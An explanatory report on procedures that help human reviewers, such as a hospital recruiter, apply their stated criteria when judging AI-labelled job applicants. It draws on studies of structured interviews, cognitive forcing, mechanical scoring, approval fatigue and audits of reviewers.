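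In some tasks, individual preferences may also be too weak to be worth eliciting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI with the answers they actually reward. An equation that treated everyone alike predicted 65.59% of their choices. Adding weights for each person, estimated from their other conversations, raised this by only 0.09 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Since weights fitted to people's own behaviour helped so little, stated weights seem unlikely to do much better. Reviewers who apply an employer's criteria to similar files may be more predictable than people chatting with an AI about whatever they like.

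No published experiment appears to have tested whether eliciting people's criteria before they see an AI's recommendation makes them keep to those criteria. The Joint Research Centre's study came close, but all its participants stated their preferences first. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to a full elicitation, a quick list or no elicitation, then give them all the same files and recommendations, including many conflict cases. Reviewers in the third group would have stated no criteria to compare with their decisions. The researchers would have to either give every group the employer's criteria or elicit the third group's criteria afterwards, when the decisions might already have changed them.

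## Review procedures that hold a decision to its criteria

After the hospital's recruiter sets her criteria, weights and scales, she has to apply them to real files that an AI system has labeled. A procedure can help when she scores a file, sees the recommendation or records her decision, and when someone audits her work. Most of the evidence on scoring comes from hiring without AI. Researchers have tested some of the later steps on people who review AI output, but seldom using criteria those people had stated.

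### Scores first, verdict last

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, describe a method for business decisions that they call the *Mediating Assessments Protocol*. A mediating assessment is a score for one important attribute, which people settle before they discuss the decision as a whole. For a board that is thinking of buying a company, the protocol works like this:

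1. The decision makers choose a handful of attributes in advance, such as the quality of the company's managers.
2. The team that investigates the company writes a chapter on each attribute and ends it with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter favours the deal. The rating leaves aside the other chapters and how important the attribute is.
3. The board takes the chapters in order. Members decide, first alone and then together, whether to accept or change each rating.
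4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has settled every rating and can see them side by side.
5. The board discusses the whole deal and votes.

The board should start with any attribute that could decide the matter on its own, such as whether a new technology works. It can also stop early if it finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. The NZ Herald quotes Kahneman as saying one purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition".

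In the hospital, the payroll manager could score each applicant's experience from the employment history alone, and someone else could mark the work tests without seeing names. The recruiter would score only the writing. B's charming letter could not raise B's score for experience, because the person scoring experience would not have read it. This is safer than asking one person to use separate scales, which didn't stop information about risk from changing people's ratings of benefit.

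Lovallo and colleagues also describe a venture capital firm that adopted the main features of the protocol. Its members used to call a company's founders "strong", which listeners could take as enthusiasm or doubt depending on their impression so far. Now the firm compares each founder with a list of founders it has already met, one quality at a time, and gives a percentile. Members said that the new process saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments. Their comments are the article's only evidence from anyone using the protocol, and Lovallo and colleagues write that measurable effects "will take years to assess". The rest of the case for the protocol comes from job interviews.

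### The evidence from interviews

In a *structured interview*, the interviewer rates several traits in a standard way before giving an overall evaluation. In an unstructured one, she talks to the applicant and forms an impression. Researchers compare the two by their *validity*, here the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), recalculated these correlations from earlier research. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a page by a company that sells tests, sets their figures beside those of a well-known 1998 review:

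| | 1998 review | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The estimates fell because of a change in how a statistical correction was applied. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, whose interview scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. This makes interviews look less predictive than they are, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards. If scores vary half as much among the people hired as among all applicants, the standard formula turns a correlation of 0.20 into 0.38. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett's team explain that earlier reviews had applied such corrections in a flawed way. Other specialists dispute some of the team's choices, but the argument is mainly about tests of mental ability.

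The gap between structured and unstructured interviews grew after the revision. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures are good evidence for structure in general, but structured interviews usually also ask everyone the same questions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of delaying the verdict. A closer example dates from 1956, when Kahneman replaced the overall ratings that Israeli army interviewers gave recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. According to Lovallo and colleagues, a simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive rating that interviewers made after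 scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

All of this is evidence about accuracy, not adherence.

### Who adds up the scores

Reviewers can combine the completed scores by *mechanical* or *holistic* combination (Neumann, 2021). Mechanical combination uses a rule that gives each piece of information an explicit weight, which can be as simple as adding a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights. In holistic combination, a person weighs everything in their head.

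Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled studies of hiring and university admissions that compared combining information about applicants by formula with combining it by judgment. Judgment consistently predicted worse, even when the people judging knew the job and the organisation well. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Decision Science News, using a formula improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. The practical gain is smaller than that figure suggests. If the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45, for example, the formula would pick the better of two applicants about 65% of the time instead of 60%. Still, the improvement takes almost no effort, since a spreadsheet can do the sum.

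This evidence counts against the last step of the Mediating Assessments Protocol, where the board weighs the ratings holistically. Protecting the scores without setting the weights would not have stopped the students in Uhlmann and Cohen's study, who favoured the male applicant for police chief by changing the weights. Lovallo and colleagues advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and because a fixed weighted sum leaves no room for intuition or for criteria that interact. Those concerns are reasonable for a board that buys one company in ten years.

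The army result suggests a compromise in which the recruiter rates her overall impression after giving all the other scores, and the spreadsheet counts that rating as one more criterion with a fixed weight. With a weight of 20%, A's lead of 0.7 on the original criteria would shrink to 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), and she would have to rate B 2.8 points higher than A on overall impression for B to draw level (0.56 / 0.2). Her intuition could decide a close case but would have to be very strong to overturn a clear one.

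### Scores filled in backwards

A recruiter who must complete three boxes before she can invite B may choose B first and then complete the boxes, and the form will look the same as if she had completed it before choosing. To make this harder, the software can lock each score once she enters it, and she can score all forty applicants on experience before she scores anyone on the work test. By the time she has a favourite, she can no longer change the experience scores, which carry half the weight.

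An auditor can also look for unexpectedly strong correlations between scores on different criteria. If a recruiter's scores for applicants' experience and writing have a correlation of 0.6, but an independent scorer finds almost no relationship between the two, the recruiter's overall impression of each applicant is probably influencing both scores. A cluster of totals just above the cut-off is another warning sign. The deal-breaker rule also needs watching, since someone who dislikes an applicant can end the process early by declaring a minor fault decisive.

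### Judging before the recommendation appears

Scoring in stages doesn't help much if the AI's "high fit" label is at the top of the file. The obvious remedy is to hide the label until the recruiter has committed to her scores. Designers call this a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they can accept an answer.

In the best-known early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary displays of AI advice and explanations. One asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's, another made people wait, and the third showed the advice only on request. Among the 199 participants, these designs reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking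 benefited more.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a hiring study by Langer and colleagues in which people who read about the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first. Reviewers may resent a tool that makes them do this work first, but they can still feel better about the decision.

Reviewers need time to make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each decision, participants saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their own. They judged eight reviews in each of three conditions and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for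 a wrong answer, and in another they earned the bonus only if they finished within 30 seconds.

The time limit slightly lowered accuracy. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have used all 30 without losing the bonus. The threat of losing money didn't help either. In some groups, people facing a penalty gave up more of their own correct answers when the AI disagreed, but the statistical models did not confirm that pressure caused this.

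Everyone in the experiment judged before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether that is better than seeing the advice at once. People are also barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so the participants had little reason to keep to their first answers. A recruiter who has just scored a file against a written scale has more reason to keep to her score. But if she has only a few seconds, she may enter a careless first answer just to see the label.

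### Keeping the AI out of the reviewer's judgement

Some researchers would go further and stop using AI as an adviser. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides the case.

The arrangement works like a majority vote of three. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a correct final answer is

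pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The final decision is right in three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, the second person sides with the first against a mistaken AI, or the second person sides with the AI against a mistaken colleague. If each person is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and the AI 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the decision is right 83% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. If the people are almost guessing (p = 0.51), that falls to 66%, which is worse than the AI alone.

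Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the arrangement was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, roughly tied in 2 and less accurate in 3. Those 3 came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51.1% of the time.

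The improvement came from cases where a person and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer in those cases.

| | AI right (21% of cases) | AI wrong (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides without advice | 71% | 47% |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not they should have. A second person had no answer to defend, so she sided with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This adds about 7.8 points to overall accuracy from the cases where the AI was right (21% × 37 points) and subtracts about 4.3 points from those where it was wrong (13% × 33 points). Overall accuracy rises because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

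The right-hand column is a concern for reviewers who are supposed to apply stated criteria. If the right answer is the one the criteria imply, the AI is wrong in conflict cases, and when the AI was wrong, the second person did much worse than someone who kept to her first answer. Perhaps the cases that mislead an AI also tend to mislead people. A hospital that mainly wants accurate predictions from a good tool might adopt this arrangement, but one that employs reviewers to catch a tool's breaches of policy should be more careful. It could give the second person the written criteria and ask for a score on each, but Berger and colleagues did not test that.

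The researchers recombined answers that people had given in other experiments, so nobody in the study worked this way. The comparison also favours the new arrangement because it brings in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the adviser arrangement had only one person throughout. For forty files, that would mean 9 to 20 extra readings. Nobody checks the cases where the first person and the AI agree. If a recruiter and an AI tool both favour fluent letters, they will often agree on candidates whose payroll experience neither has assessed closely.

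### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

The hospital can ask the recruiter to explain her final decision when she makes it. If it asks for a reason only when she overrides the tool, accepting the recommendation becomes the easier choice, as it was in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people had to type their corrections. Asking for a reason whether she accepts or overrides removes that difference in effort.

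The reason should refer to a criterion and to something in the file, so that a colleague can check it. For example, a reviewer could write "two years running a payroll for 60 people, which earns 7 for experience" rather than "good overall fit".

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether people check an AI system more carefully if they expect to explain themselves. In Graz, Austria, 93 people, nine in ten of them students, used a dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The dashboard contained three deliberate errors per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

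One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make mistakes and that it was essential to check. The third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
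| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more on some measures, but it didn't lead them to choose significantly more suitable applicants. The warned group spent less time on the applicants' main pages for both jobs, which contradicts Kupfer and colleagues' statement that all the measures of checking leaned in the same direction. The warned group also rated its decisions more highly, partly because the rating included a question about whether people had considered all the information. Still, a warning that raises confidence without improving decisions could do harm.

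The instruction about responsibility made people feel more responsible but had no other significant effect. Kupfer and colleagues cite more promising results from earlier flight simulations, in which people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy were less prone to automation bias. They also cite research suggesting that people do better when they must answer for how they decided rather than for the result.

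The null results are not conclusive. Each group had about 30 people, too few to detect a modest effect, and even those with basic instructions chose, on average, more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room to improve. Across all participants, those who opened more pages also chose better, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49 for the pages that could reveal errors, but careful people may do both. The experiment also did not test reasons tied to criteria. Participants expected some questions at the end, and those in the responsibility group never had to justify anything.

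Reviewers under pressure will also write stock reasons. If "meets the criteria" appears under forty decisions, the problem is obvious, but varied phrases can be just as empty. A colleague could take ten of the recruiter's reasons, without names, and try to match them to the ten files. Random matching gets one right on average, so seven or eight correct matches would show that the reasons describe particular applicants. They might still not be the reasons she acted on, because she can choose B first and then look for a respectable fact, or copy the tool's explanation. The jam study also suggests that having to give reasons can push people towards whatever is easiest to put into words.

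### The professor with the broken leg

Rules that keep a reviewer to her criteria can also stop her from using a fact that plainly matters. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued for formulas over expert judgement, gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are too rare to have been included in it, so nobody sensible would stand by its prediction.

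A hospital recruiter might learn that an applicant's main reference was forged, or that the hospital is about to take over the firm whose payroll the applicant runs. Unlike a spreadsheet that adds up scores, the Mediating Assessments Protocol lets the recruiter treat the forgery as a deal-breaker and consider the takeover in the final discussion.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files contain a real exception. A recruiter notices 16 of them, but also wrongly sees an exception in 10% of the other 980 files, or 98. Only 16 of the 114 exceptions she finds, or 14%, are real.

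Banning exceptions would exclude all 16 real ones. A better procedure is to have a colleague confirm that the fact behind each exception is true and relevant to the job. If the colleague upholds 15 of the real exceptions and 10 of the others, 60% of the upheld exceptions are real. A broken leg is easy to confirm because anyone can see it and understand why it matters. As with a changed definition, the colleague should not know which applicant the exception would help.

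### Too many cases

Careful procedures take time. If scoring a file by criterion and writing a reason takes five minutes, 400 files take more than 33 hours, and a recruiter can review only 96 in an eight-hour day. Asked to do all 400 in that time, she will enter quick scores and stock reasons. Mitchell and colleagues describe this approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents. In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, the developers Perplexity and Anthropic both named it as a serious weakness of asking people to approve each action.

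Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only uncertain actions or those with a large impact should go to a person. At the hospital, the recruiter would then fully review applicants near the cut-off and let the tool handle the rest. But the tool can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it wrongly scores an applicant 2 out of 10 because it can't read a foreign qualification, the recruiter won't review that applicant. The recruiter should also review a random sample of the applicants far from the cut-off. If the tool is wrong about 5% of them, a random sample of 30 will include at least one error about four times in five (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79).

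Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave when they stop approving every action. It found that experienced users let Anthropic's agents act without approval more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted the agents more often. Perhaps experienced users were saving their attention for the steps that needed it. They may also have had more to interrupt, because more actions went ahead unchecked. These users were directing agents for their own purposes, which gave them stronger reasons to notice when something went wrong than a recruiter has when deciding about strangers.

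### Auditing the reviewers

After some weeks, the hospital can audit whether the procedure is working. There seem to be no published trials of such audits in organisations that use AI recommendations, so the case for them rests on what each technique can do separately.

The most direct technique is to plant conflict cases, as Kupfer and colleagues did with their faulty dashboard. Ten clear-cut cases with invented applicants are enough to find a serious problem, but not to distinguish a good reviewer from a very good one. A recruiter who follows her criteria in 90% of such cases will get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, while one who follows them in half will do so 83% of the time.

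The hospital should tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones, and should remove the invented applicants before anyone invites them. It could also show reviewers the cases they missed. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of industrial control tasks in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training checked it more carefully later. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when an AI got its first three figures wrong, but they did not tell participants about those errors.

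The second technique is to compare each reviewer's fitted weights with her stated ones, using someone else's scores for the files. Having several reviewers judge the same files also tests whether they are consistent with one another. Lovallo and colleagues call this a "noise audit" and say that evaluations by supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more. If recruiters with the same criteria reach very different judgments, at least some of them are not applying those criteria as written.

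Finally, an auditor should read the reasons for a sample of acceptances as well as for overrides, because otherwise a recruiter can avoid scrutiny by accepting every AI recommendation. The auditor should count a confirmed exception as a success. If the hospital only counts departures from the criteria, a recruiter can avoid scrutiny by ignoring facts that justify an exception. The auditor should also look at what the exceptions have in common. If five overrides in a month all mention the new payroll software, the hospital should add the software to its criteria before it advertises the next vacancy.
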